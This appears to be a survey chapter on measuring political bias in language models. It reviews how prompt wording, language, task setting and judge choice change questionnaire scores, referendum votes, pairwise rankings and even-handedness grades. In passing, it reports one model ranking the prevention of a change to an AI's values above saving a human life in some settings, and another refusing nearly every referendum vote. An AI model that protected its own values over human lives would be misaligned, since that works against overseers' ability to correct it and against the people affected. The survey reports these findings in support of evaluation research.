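Splitting a set of prompts in half shows how consistent a format's results are, but only for the kinds of prompt in the set. If every prompt is in English and asks for a one-word answer, the two halves can agree perfectly even if the results would differ in Spanish or in a blog post. Researchers have therefore varied the wording, language and task, first with ratings and later with comparisons.

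### Early tests of ratings

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, reviewed 12 earlier studies that had given language models the Political Compass Test. Only three had done more to check that the results were robust than repeat the same prompt. The researchers then gave the test to GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B using ten versions of the opening question and keeping everything else the same. The table shows how far each model moved between two of these versions.

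| Model | Opening question | Economic score | Social score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | How it "perceives" the proposition | −1.5 | −1.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | "State your opinion" | −3.2 | −4.4 |
| Mistral 7B | Its "perspective" on the proposition | −3.6 | −5.2 |
| Mistral 7B | How it "perceives" the proposition | −6.0 | −3.5 |

Each model moved about three points in a straight line across the compass, whose axes are each 20 points long. That is further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the website's own chart for the 2020 election, but the website placed the two men close together, so the comparison makes the shift sound bigger than it is. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten wordings.

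Individual answers were less consistent. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral to 14. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts", but disagreed when asked for its "view".

Some of these reversals probably came from near-ties. Röttger and colleagues set the temperature to zero, so a model that was 51% likely to agree always agreed, and a tiny change in wording could flip the answer. Debevc and colleagues later found that when the temperature is lowered, a capable model's total variability stays about the same, but more of it comes from sensitivity to the prompt. A researcher who runs one prompt at temperature zero will see almost no variation and may wrongly conclude that the score is stable.

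Changing the task had a larger and more one-sided effect. Röttger and colleagues asked the same two models to write short pieces, such as blog posts, that took a clear stance on each proposition. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in writing. Mistral did the same on 23, and neither model shifted the other way on any proposition. This pattern looks like acquiescence in the multiple-choice format, although a tendency to object in opinion pieces would also produce it.

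Either way, the change in response habits looked like a change in ideology. About two thirds of the switches that affected the economic axis moved the score to the right, and most of those that affected the social axis moved it toward libertarian. Röttger and colleagues recommend "local" claims, which apply only to the settings tested, instead of "global" claims about a model's politics.

A larger test in the same year used more practical questions. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues took 239 statements from voting-advice questionnaires in seven European countries. For each statement, they wrote three paraphrases, a negated version and a version with the opposite meaning. They presented the statements with six instructions, reversed the order of the answer labels and sampled 30 answers to each prompt. For comparison, six students answered a sample of 50 statements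 in several versions.

| Respondent | Agreement between original and paraphrase | Agreement between original and negation | Same answer under all six instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.52 | −0.11 | 36% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | 83% |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | 75% |
| Students | 0.90 | −0.69 | not tested |

The agreement figures are Cohen's kappa values. A consistent respondent should score close to 1 on paraphrases and close to −1 on negations, because adding "not" should reverse the answer. Llama 2 70B matched the students on paraphrases but did far worse on negations.

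That gap matters because reversed statements correct for acquiescence only if a model processes the reversal correctly. If it misses the "not" and gives both versions the same answer, the two answers cancel out, which moves its score towards the centre and hides any real leaning.

To exclude unstable answers, Ceron and colleagues analysed a statement only if the model passed every test on it. On the remaining statements, the larger models favoured environmental protection and a bigger welfare state, but also law and order. The two smallest models gave too few reliable answers to assess their positions in most policy areas. Screening removes answers that depend on the wording, but it also removes statements on which a model is undecided, which can make the model look more opinionated than it is.

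### How one model can move while the order holds

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether political questionnaires still give unstable results. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave seven recent models the Political Compass Test and two similar questionnaires, SapplyValues and 8Values, each with ten introductions based on Röttger and colleagues' wordings. Differences between models explained 90% to 98% of the variance in scores, and wording explained less than 2%. Debevc and colleagues tested eight open models in 14 languages and concluded that a single pass through the Political Compass Test is unreliable.

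The first result uses a statistic called eta-squared, or the share of variance explained:

η² = sum of squares between models / total sum of squares

The total is the sum of the squared distances between each score and the overall average. The part that lies between models is the same sum with each score replaced by its model's average. The share for wordings is calculated the same way, with each score replaced by the average for its wording.

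Here are invented economic scores for two groups of three models, each tested with three wordings:

| Model | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −8 | −7 | −6 | −7 |
| B | −2 | −4 | −3 | −3 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| | | | | |
| D | −4.5 | −3.5 | −2.5 | −3.5 |
| E | −2 | −4 | −3 | −3 |
| F | −2.5 | −1.5 | −3.5 | −2.5 |

In the first group, the total sum of squares is 102, and 96 of that comes from differences between models, so η² is 94%. Every wording puts A on the left, B in the middle and C on the right. But each model's score still moves by two points across wordings, so someone who tested only A could report −8 or −6.

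The models in the second group move by the same amounts, but their averages are only half a point apart. The total is 7.5, of which 1.5 lies between models, so η² falls to 20%. The order of the models also changes with the wording. D is furthest left under the first wording, E under the second and F under the third. A high share of variance therefore depends on which models a researcher includes. Adding one far-right model to a study would raise that share without making any other model more stable.

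The share for wordings is zero in both groups because the average score is −3 under every wording. This share counts only shifts that the models have in common. When a wording moves one model left and another right, the shifts cancel in the average and count toward the remaining variance, called the interaction. Röttger and colleagues' results suggest that this happens. Asking how a model "perceives" a proposition gave one of Mistral's most left-wing economic scores and one of GPT-3.5's least left-wing.

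In Sakhawat and colleagues' study, differences between models accounted for 96.9% of the variance on the economic axis of the Political Compass, and wording accounted for 0.5%. The other 2.6% or so came from shifts in opposite directions and random variation. If the scores had a standard deviation of two points, all the variation not due to differences between models would amount to about a third of a point. The recent models therefore probably moved less than GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B did in 2024, though Sakhawat and colleagues describe the shifts as "modest but non-zero".

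Debevc and colleagues had reason to be more pessimistic, since they changed much more than the opening question. One of their instructions told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When the models wrote an answer before choosing an option, this instruction was associated with a more authoritarian score in all 12 model variants, by 0.59 to 3.12 points. They also tested some very small models, and they tried to determine where each model stands, which is harder than determining which of several models is further left.

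So the two conclusions are compatible. One pass may be enough to rank models that are far apart, but it is a poor basis for saying that a particular model scores −3.2, or that it is slightly to the left of a model with a similar score.

### Stable scores that measure something else

A score can also be stable under rewording without measuring what its name suggests. Across models, economic scores from the three questionnaires correlated at 0.91 or higher. The social axis of the Political Compass, however, correlated at only 0.03 with the SapplyValues measure of authority, but at 0.72 with its measure of cultural progressivism. A model that scores as "libertarian" on the compass may therefore give progressive answers about sex and religion without showing much opposition to state power.

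Sakhawat and colleagues also checked whether the questionnaire scores predicted behaviour on another task. They had 26 models read the headline and opening paragraph of 1,063 news articles and label each one's slant on a seven-step scale from far left to far right. The models recognised far-left articles more accurately than far-right ones. However, a model's questionnaire scores did not significantly predict its errors on centrist or right-leaning articles, or the gap between its errors on far-left and far-right articles.

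The study is weak evidence that no relationship exists. With 26 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one. The result for the gap between the extremes came close to significance, with a p-value of 0.066. Nearly all the models were also in the same quadrant of the compass, which left little variation in ideology to use as a predictor. The reference labels described news outlets rather than individual articles, which would also make a real effect harder to detect.

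Labelling an article also tests a model's political knowledge more than its own position. The finding is still a reason not to assume that a model's questionnaire score will carry over to classification.

However, political instructions can affect such work. Debevc and colleagues told models to adopt political roles and then judge whether each of 30 debate topics expressed positive or negative sentiment towards its subject. Accuracy fell by 9 to 12 percentage points on average for left-wing, right-wing, libertarian and authoritarian roles, and by about 3 points for a centrist one. This doesn't contradict the news study, because an instruction to play a Marxist is a much stronger influence than the differences between ordinary chatbots.

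### Language

In *Same Model, Different Politics?*, Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026) gave three OpenAI models the official English and Spanish versions of the Political Compass Test. They averaged the scores over a neutral prompt and five personas from Argentine politics, with three runs of each.

| Model | Economic, English | Economic, Spanish | Social, English | Social, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
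| GPT-3.5 | −2.77 | −1.72 | −4.15 | −4.24 |
| GPT-4o | −1.86 | −2.15 | −4.57 | −4.90 |
| GPT-5.2 | −3.65 | −3.34 | −5.20 | −5.77 |

All six averages are in the left-libertarian quadrant, and GPT-5.2 is furthest left economically in both languages. But GPT-3.5 is to the left of GPT-4o in English and to the right of it in Spanish, so a single-language study's conclusion about which way OpenAI's models moved between those two versions would depend on the language. The models' order on the social axis is the same in both languages.

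Models with close scores can change order between languages even when most of the variance lies between models. In these figures, two of the three models change places between English and Spanish, although differences between models account for 80% of the variance in the six economic scores. The shift that all three models share between the two languages accounts for 6%, and the remaining 14% comes from models responding differently to the change of language.

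The difference between the English and Spanish answers could come from the models or from the questionnaire. If the Spanish version of a statement is slightly stronger than the English one, a model with the same political leaning in both languages should answer differently. Levy Yeyati and colleagues say that their design can't separate these explanations. Testing several independent Spanish translations would help, because a shift that appeared in all of them would be less likely to come from one translator's wording.

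Results for 14 languages suggest that differences between languages come more from translation and wording than from national politics. Debevc and colleagues found that language typically moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian shifted scores about as much as French and German, so the effect was not confined to languages with little training data. Changing the language usually left the broad layout of the compass intact. When the researchers told a model to answer as a left-libertarian or a right-wing authoritarian, the two sets of answers stayed on their own sides in every language.

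Shifts of that size are small compared with the effect of such roles. Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 on economics without a role, −7.42 as a Marxist and +6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire. But a half-point shift can reorder models that start less than a point apart, as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o did.

### Comparisons under small changes

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether their utilities, the scores they fitted to pairwise choices, survived changes of this kind. They used GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini and made five sorts of change:

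- They translated the questions and options into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish.
- They altered capital letters, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors.
- They rephrased the question, for example from "Which option do you prefer?" to "Which of these choices would you select?"
- They replaced the labels A and B with others, such as Red and Blue or 1 and 2.
- They placed the question after a long record of unrelated software work.

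In each case, they refitted the utilities and correlated them with those from the other versions. The correlations were all high, unlike those with randomly generated utilities. They also tracked seven outcomes as the software record grew longer and found almost no drift.

These results are weak evidence that comparisons are more robust than ratings, because the tests differ in almost every respect. Rephrasing the opening question moved GPT-3.5 by three points on the Political Compass, which uses ratings. Mazeika and colleagues tested comparisons on newer models and measured stability with correlations, which can stay high even when scores shift enough to produce a large distance on the compass.

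The high correlations in these checks can't rule out a shift in a model's political lean, because the items were not a set of political proposals. Suppose that switching to Spanish raised a model's utility for every left-wing policy by 0.3 and lowered it for every right-wing policy by the same amount. The model's lean would shift left by 0.6. But if policies were only a small part of a list that also included receiving a kayak and an asteroid hitting the Earth, the correlation between its utilities in the two languages would barely change.

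Ratings can look as stable as pairwise comparisons when researchers test both for the same kind of stability. The models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested kept their relative positions across ten wordings, even though their scores changed. A fair comparison of the two formats would apply the same changes to the same political items and use the same measure of stability. No published study appears to have done this.

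### Comparisons in realistic tasks

People seldom ask a chatbot to choose between A and B without a purpose, so Trhlik and colleagues had five models make choices either in response to a plain question or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The models, which ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, could reason for up to 768 tokens before answering and made 1.2 million choices in total. The items were countries and outcomes such as a death averted, a sum of money received or a nuclear war, so the results do not concern party politics.

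In the first experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six qualities, including which had "cooler people" and which was more democratic. The researchers tested whether the choices differed significantly between each pair of settings. For Llama 3.3 70B, they also tested the effect of paraphrases and of temperature:

| What changed | Share of tests with a significant difference |
|---|---|
| The task | 37% |
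| The wording | 10% |
| The temperature | 5% |

Temperature had no clear effect, since about 5% of tests would show a difference by chance at the usual significance threshold. The task mattered much more than the wording, and it mattered even for factual questions. Across all five models, choices differed significantly in 40% of tests on matters of taste and 31% of tests on democracy and life expectancy.

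Settings also changed a lean that earlier researchers had treated as a fixed property of a model. All five models ranked richer countries of the "Global North" relatively higher when asked the plain question, and countries of the "Global South" relatively higher when writing a video script. A study that used only the plain question would have found each model close to the most pro-North result in its range. If political choices vary in the same way, a bare forced choice could be a poor guide to a model's average preference across its uses.

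In the second experiment, the overall order of the 50 outcomes changed little between settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between pairs of settings. However, about 61% of outcomes had a significantly different rank in at least one pair.

Both figures can be true because a rank correlation over a wide range of items depends mostly on the large differences between them. If 50 outcomes fall into ten groups of five, from the worst to the best, and a new setting reverses the order within every group, the rank correlation between the two orders is still 0.98. Trhlik and colleagues found such reordering among outcomes of the same type. For Qwen3-30B, the order of outcomes about human life correlated at only 0.42 between the two settings that differed most.

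Some rankings changed seriously between settings. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a change to an AI's values above preventing one death there for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three settings. Political rankings could have the same weakness. A model might rank every left-wing proposal above every right-wing one in all settings, but put healthcare above climate policy in some settings and below it in others.

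The implied exchange rates moved most. To calculate them, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero and divided one outcome's utility by another's. If saving a life scores 3 and saving 100 dogs scores 1, the life is worth three times as much as the dogs. If the life still scores 3 in another setting but the dogs score 0.5, the ratio doubles to six, though the order hasn't changed. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest.

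That figure partly reflects random error, because it compares the largest and smallest of five estimates. The typical difference between two settings was smaller, at 1.55-fold. Ratios also become erratic when the denominator is close to zero, which helps explain why the change exceeded 20-fold for about one pair in ten. Still, a claim such as "this model would trade ten lives in one country for one in another" is much less secure than a claim about which country's lives it prefers to save.

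The most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was the most sensitive to the setting, and the smallest, Llama 3.1 8B, was the least. This seems to conflict with Ceron and colleagues' finding that larger models are more reliable. A better model may be unaffected by irrelevant changes in wording but respond more to a real change in the task. Another possible explanation is that a small model's choices are noisy, which makes any effect of the setting harder to detect.

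A change of setting may also be a legitimate reason to answer differently. A model that helps with a Reddit post might tailor its choice to what a Reddit user would probably want, and many people would call that good writing assistance. Trhlik and colleagues note that they can't distinguish this tailoring from a change in the model's own preferences. Variation between settings therefore can't simply be treated as measurement error, as variation from swapping "view" for "opinion" can.

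### What averaging can fix

Averaging over wordings works well when each wording shifts the score in a random direction. Suppose two models are one point apart on the economic axis, and wording shifts each model's score independently with a standard deviation of one point. A single wording puts the models in the wrong order about 24% of the time, while the average of ten independent wordings does so about 1% of the time. Ten paraphrases that differ by one word are not fully independent, so they help less than ten prompts that differ in structure. Using the same prompts for both models also helps, because any shift they share cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

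Averaging results over many wordings does not remove an error that all the wordings share. If every version asks whether the model agrees with a statement, acquiescence affects every version and therefore the average. Averaging also does not correct faults in the questionnaire itself, such as an axis that mixes authority with cultural values.

Averaging over the order of the options can also make a model that ignores the content look centrist. Debevc and colleagues checked for this by measuring the share of answers that pointed in the left-libertarian direction. For Gemma 3 1B, the share was 50% on both axes, the same as chance, so its central position showed a lack of political content rather than moderation. For Gemma 3 27B, it was 71% on the economic axis and 70% on the social one. Publishing this share next to the average would let readers distinguish a moderate model from one that ignores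 the content.

A smaller spread doesn't guarantee a better estimate. With "thinking" mode on, Qwen models' social scores varied about half as much between prompts as with it off, but their economic scores moved left by 0.33 points on average. In a small set of matched prompts, models that reasoned before answering scored 1.91 points further left economically than models that picked an option directly. Averaging each method's results would give two precise but different estimates, and the scores alone wouldn't be enough to tell which is right.

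In pairwise comparisons, averaging over wordings makes the win rates more stable, but pooling choices from different settings can hide strong preferences. Suppose a model prefers a carbon tax to new railways 88% of the time when it writes news articles and 12% of the time when it writes Reddit posts. With equal numbers of each, the tax wins 50% of the time and the two policies look tied. If four fifths of the prompts are news articles, the tax wins 73% of the time and looks clearly preferred. Fitting a separate ranking to each setting avoids this problem and shows whether the order of the policies changes between settings. A researcher who needs one overall ranking has to decide how much weight to give each setting, ideally using data on how people use the model.

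Separate scores for each language are also more useful than an average, for both pointwise ratings and pairwise comparisons. An average of English and Spanish scores doesn't describe any user's experience of a chatbot, because each user sees the answers in one language at a time. Separate scores show whether the order of two models changes between languages.

Pairwise comparisons also lack a fixed reference point, and testing more settings doesn't provide one. Adding "make no change to current law" to the list of policies can provide one, but how strongly a model favors that option may also vary with the setting. Researchers should therefore include it in every setting and check whether the same policies still rank above it.

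## Do the scores match a model's political answers and decisions?

A political score can be consistent across wordings and languages and still be a poor predictor of what a model writes or recommends. Sakhawat and colleagues tested this on news articles and found no clear link between questionnaire scores and labelling errors. Other researchers have compared questionnaire answers with votes on real laws, and policy rankings with the quality of a model's work. Some studies judge the answers that users would read, without asking for the model's views.

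### From questionnaire to ballot

Swiss citizens vote on federal proposals four times a year, and nearly all members of their National Council have filled in Smartvote, the questionnaire that Barmettler gave to 66 models. It has 75 questions, such as whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Barmettler left out eight questions about dividing a budget and coded the other answers as 0 ("no"), 25 ("rather no"), 75 ("rather yes") or 100 ("yes"). Agreement with a party is

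agreement = 100 × (1 − average squared gap / 100²)

If a member answered "yes" to a question, a model that answers "rather yes" has a gap of 25 and scores 93.75 on that question, while a model that answers "no" has a gap of 100 and scores 0.

Barmettler then asked nine leading models of early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to vote yes or no on 48 proposals that Swiss voters had decided between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main test, the models received the government's short German summary of each proposal. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused almost every time, which left eight models whose votes could be compared with the parties' official voting recommendations.

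| Average of the eight models | Smartvote | Referendums |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between agreement and a party's place from left to right | −0.77 | +0.34 |
| Agreement with the Social Democrats minus agreement with the Centre party | +4 points | −22 points |

On the referendums, agreement peaked in the middle instead of falling from left to right as it had before, and five of the eight models agreed most with the Centre party. All eight shifted in the same direction. Agreement with the Social Democrats fell by 37 points, compared with 6 for the centre-right FDP. Some of the overall drop comes from replacing four possible answers with two, but Barmettler points out that this change can't reverse the order of the parties.

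A model's position on Smartvote also did not predict whether it would side with the left or the right on the referendums (ρ = −0.25). This is weaker evidence than the shift itself, because a rank correlation across eight models has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and the models' Smartvote positions varied little.

### Voting against the status quo

Voting "no" in a referendum means keeping the law as it stands, which gives the vote a fixed reference point that a ranking of policies lacks. But a "no" can be left-wing or right-wing, depending on the proposal. Rejecting a climate law pleases the right, while rejecting a ban on face coverings mostly pleases the left.

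Grok 4.20 voted yes on three of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on eight. To test whether ideology explained this, Barmettler separated the 23 proposals on which "yes" was the progressive vote from the 17 on which it was the conservative one. Grok rejected 91% of the progressive proposals and 94% of the conservative ones, and Mistral rejected 78% and 88%. Neither difference was significant, so both models seem to have had a general bias against change.

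Such a habit can look like a political position. Suppose a left-wing party recommends "yes" on 30 of 50 proposals and a centrist party on 20. A model that always votes no agrees with the left-wing party 40% of the time and with the centrist party 60% of the time. It would be classified as centrist even though its votes don't depend on what the proposals say.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the other six models voted yes about as often as no. Barmettler suggests that models endorse progressive principles but are less likely to support specific laws that have costs. That may be right, although a minimum wage of 4,000 francs is quite specific. The two tests also cover different issues, and one compares models with individual members' answers while the other compares them with party recommendations.

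The models may also have remembered the results. GPT-5.4 voted with the majority on 47 of the 48 proposals. Memory could explain the shift towards the centre, because a model that repeated the results would agree most with the parties that had won most often, and those are likely to be near the middle. Barmettler argues that it can't, because knowing the result doesn't determine which party a model agrees with. Command A matched 80% of the results from before its release and 75% of those from after it, and Llama 4 matched 75% and 62.5%. Neither drop is statistically significant, but just eight votes took place after each release, so the test could detect only a very large effect.

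Some votes also changed with the language. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four national languages on 98% of proposals, while Mistral did so on half. Llama voted yes 65% of the time in German and 94% in Italian. A researcher who tested Llama only in Italian would probably have reported a strong tendency to vote yes rather than a political position.

The study gives no reason to prefer either ratings or comparisons, since both of its tests ask about one proposal at a time. It shows that a political lean measured with one set of questions may not appear with another, even when both sets deal with policy in the same country. It also gives a reason to report how often a model chooses the status quo, separately from its left–right score.

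### Policy preferences as incentives

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* tested whether a model works harder when success would bring about something it ranks highly in pairwise comparisons. The researchers told seven models that they were entering a competition, and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their entry won. The models wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese passages into English.

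The researchers ran each task twice and changed only the promised outcome. One version offered an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three judge models then compared the two pieces of work without knowing what either had been written for. They could declare a tie, and the researchers left ties out of the results:

| What differed between the two prompts | Share of decided comparisons won |
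|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome, against a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort, against none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer, against a "skilled" one | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome, against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first result is consistent with no effect, with a 95% interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. The other three show that the models could write better or worse essays and that the judges could tell. Letting the models reason before writing made no difference.

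Of the 8,400 pairs of entries, 2,100 involved political policies. The models' policy rankings look clearly left-leaning. Five of the seven models ranked a nationwide ban on abortion last among 136 policies, and five ranked a larger Child Tax Credit in their top three. Yet even when two policies' scores were far apart, the entry written for the preferred policy was not reliably better.

The rankings also didn't run purely from left to right. MiMo V2.5 Pro's top-ranked policy was a requirement for AI developers to assess risks, and Kimi K2.5, MiMo and Qwen3.5 9B all ranked reinstating the military draft near the bottom. Many of the lowest-ranked policies were both conservative and drastic, so their low scores may be partly due to how drastic they were.

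The researchers conclude that coherent choices shouldn't count as evidence that a model has goals it will act on. That seems fair for the quality of a model's work but is less informative about politics, because a translator should produce the same translation whoever is paying, and most users would want the same from a model. A closer test would be whether a model that ranks gun control highly also writes more favourably about it. The study cites earlier work by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences matched their refusals and their advice on donations but had mixed or no effects on task performance. A ranking may therefore be a better guide to a model's recommendations than to its effort.

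This limits what a pairwise ranking can show, however well it predicts further choices of the same kind. It doesn't strengthen the case for ratings, because the researchers didn't test whether ratings predict behaviour.

### Three ways to judge a written answer

Evaluations of free text judge a model's behaviour directly, so they don't have to infer it from a score, but someone must decide what a neutral answer looks like. Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who ran the study behind the Polarization Research Lab's dashboard, let the public decide. The two largest American developers used their own models as judges, in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025).

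| Measure | Judge | Scale | What counts as neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived slant | 10,007 Americans | Average of judgements that an answer leans left, right or neither way | People see no slant on average |
| Even-handedness | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Percentage, for pairs of answers | Both sides get equally good help |
| Bias score | GPT-5 thinking | 0 to 1, for single answers | The answer shows none of five kinds of bias |

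All three use short exchanges, mostly about American politics, so none shows what happens over a long conversation or in another country.

### What people perceive

In the study described in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), people perceived nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of 30 questions. The 30 questions included whether the United States should keep the death penalty. Republicans saw a left-wing slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats saw one in the models of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which people on average saw as neutral.

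Hall (2025), in *AI's Political Architecture*, describes a later run with models released by late summer 2025. Every major model except Gemini again scored as noticeably left-leaning, but Grok had replaced OpenAI's models as the most slanted.

The study combines features of both formats. People saw answers side by side, but they also judged whether an answer was slanted and in which direction, and the researchers averaged those judgements. The finding that nearly all the companies' models lean left depends on the judgements of direction, which work like ratings with a midpoint. Seeing the answers together may still have influenced these judgements, because a balanced answer can look conservative next to a strongly progressive one. The researchers could measure this effect by showing some people only a single answer. Without such a test, the study can't show which format works better.

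Perception is also an imperfect standard. Hall acknowledges that people may see a factually correct answer as slanted, or a false one as neutral. When the researchers told models to be neutral, the answers included more words such as "balance" and "complex", and people found them less slanted and better. Some of that improvement could come from the cautious tone rather than a fairer choice of arguments.

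### Equal help for both sides

Anthropic's evaluation has 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair makes the same request from opposing political perspectives, for example by asking for an argument for Democratic healthcare policy and one for Republican healthcare policy. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other does badly. The grader also records how often answers mention opposing views and how often the model refuses.

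| Model | Even-handedness |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% |

Anthropic treats the top four models as roughly equal and warns that results can vary between runs and with each model's settings. These models date from 2025, but Anthropic still included a section on political bias and even-handedness in a 2026 safety report.

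The grader judges whether the model treated the two sides in a pair equally, rather than choosing the better or more conservative answer as in a usual pairwise comparison. A score of 100% therefore means equal treatment in every pair, but a lower score doesn't show which side the model favored. A model that helps the left more in 5% of pairs gets the same score as one that helps the right more in 5%. Reporting which side got the better answer in each uneven pair would distinguish them.

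Anthropic's grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human graders agreed with one another 85% of the time in a similar exercise. Both figures look high partly because most pairs pass. The six models score about 90% on average, and two graders who passed 90% of pairs at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Corrected for chance as Cohen's kappa does, 92% becomes about 0.56 and 85% becomes about 0.17. These estimates are rough because the samples may have had different pass rates, but they suggest that people found it hard to agree on even-handedness.

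The choice of judge mattered most for Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Anthropic also couldn't set exactly the same threshold for both graders, because Claude's grades came from token probabilities, which were not available for GPT-5.

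### Scoring one answer at a time

OpenAI's evaluation is pointwise. It has about 500 prompts, with five versions of each question that range from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. The grader looks for five faults in each answer:

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
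- covering one side of an issue more fully than the other
- refusing to engage without a good reason.

Lower scores mean less bias. The o3 model scored 0.138 and GPT-4o 0.107, and OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models reduced bias by about 30%. Answers to neutral prompts showed little bias. Charged liberal prompts pulled the models away from neutrality more than charged conservative ones.

A score of zero is hard to reach. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate the objectivity it wanted didn't score zero, so a model's score is more informative when reported alongside the reference answers' score.

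OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. That figure depends heavily on how few responses are political. If one response in a thousand dealt with a contested political question, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the political ones. Users would learn more from the share of political responses that are biased.

The same model can do well by one company's definition and badly by the other's. Suppose a chatbot agrees with every user, giving progressives a passionate case for gun control and conservatives an equally passionate case for gun rights. It would do well on even-handedness because it treats both sides the same, but badly on OpenAI's measure, which penalises it each time it amplifies the user's stance.

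Neither company reports testing both formats on the same answers. Tripathi and colleagues found that style affects model judges' verdicts more when they compare answers than when they score each one separately, which is a point in favour of OpenAI's approach. But a judge that sees one answer at a time can't detect when a user with the opposite view would have received a longer, better answer.

### Who should judge?

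Hall objects that companies shouldn't grade themselves. A model that has learned a political bias may not detect it in another model's answers, and the public may not trust the result even if the grading is fair. Hall also reports that models' judgements of slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans.

The measures can give very different results, as they did for Grok. Anthropic's grader scored Grok 4 as 96% even-handed, while the public judged Grok the most left-leaning model in the late-summer run. The versions and settings may have differed, but both results could also be right, because a model can write equally good essays for either party on request and still favour one side when asked a neutral question. Gemini, however, did well on both measures.

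### Leading questions

The wording of a supposedly neutral question can also make a model's answer lean politically. Researchers often build prompts from templates such as "What is your opinion on [X]?" *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) compared templated prompts with ones that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote after seeing examples from real chat logs. Both sets covered three policy issues and three international conflicts, and included requests for information, opinions and help with writing.

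Three open-weight models from China, France and the United States judged the answers. None came from the developers of the models under test, which avoids the most obvious form of self-grading. The judges used a scale from 1 (entirely on one side) through 3 (neutral or ambivalent) to 5 (entirely on the other). Chalkidis took the majority verdict, averaged it over the prompts in each category and subtracted 3, so zero is neutral and 2 is the maximum in either direction. The table shows how far GPT-5.4 mini leaned when the prompts were meant to be neutral:

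| Topic and direction of lean | Task | Templates | Model-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, towards urgent action | Information | 1.63 | 0.39 |
| | Opinion | 1.03 | 0.30 |
| | Writing | 1.56 | 0.06 |
| Russia–Ukraine war, towards Ukraine | Information | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| | Opinion | 1.16 | 0.26 |
| | Writing | 1.36 | 0.02 |

A study would have found a strong lean on both topics if it had used only templates, but a slight one if it had used only the other prompts. Across all 18 combinations of topic and task, the average distance from neutral was 0.48 with templates and 0.07 without. Climate change and the war in Ukraine accounted for 85% of the difference.

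Chalkidis traces the problem to the inserted phrases. "The climate change and the appropriate policy response" implies that a response is needed, and "the Russian invasion" suggests disapproval to many readers. Each phrase has to fit every template, which leaves little room to remove such hints. When people ranked prompts by how likely a real user was to type them, they placed the model-written prompts level with real ones and the templates clearly lower.

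Models distinguished templates from real prompts even more sharply than people did, so they may answer the templates as tests. Chalkidis didn't check whether this changes their answers. The study's results don't favour either format, because the main finding is about prompts and all the scores are ratings by judge models.

Neutral prompts can also miss a lean that one-sided prompts bring out. With the model-written prompts, GPT-5.4 mini averaged 0.00 when users asked for neutral help writing about immigration. It averaged 1.82 towards more open immigration when they asked for a text supporting that, but only 0.85 towards restrictions when they asked for a text supporting those. Anthropic's paired method is designed to catch this kind of imbalance, and Chalkidis's scale also shows its direction.

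The gap could reflect caution about hostile language as well as political preference, and the judges' own leanings could also affect it. Chalkidis checked the three judges against one another but not against people. The judges agreed less on answers to model-written prompts (an alpha of 0.82, versus 0.91 for templates), probably because those answers were more hedged.

An average of zero on this scale, like the neutral answers in Mahajan and colleagues' dilemmas, is hard to interpret by itself. It could come from a model that is balanced every time or from one that takes different sides with different users. Publishing the share of answers at each of the five points would show which.
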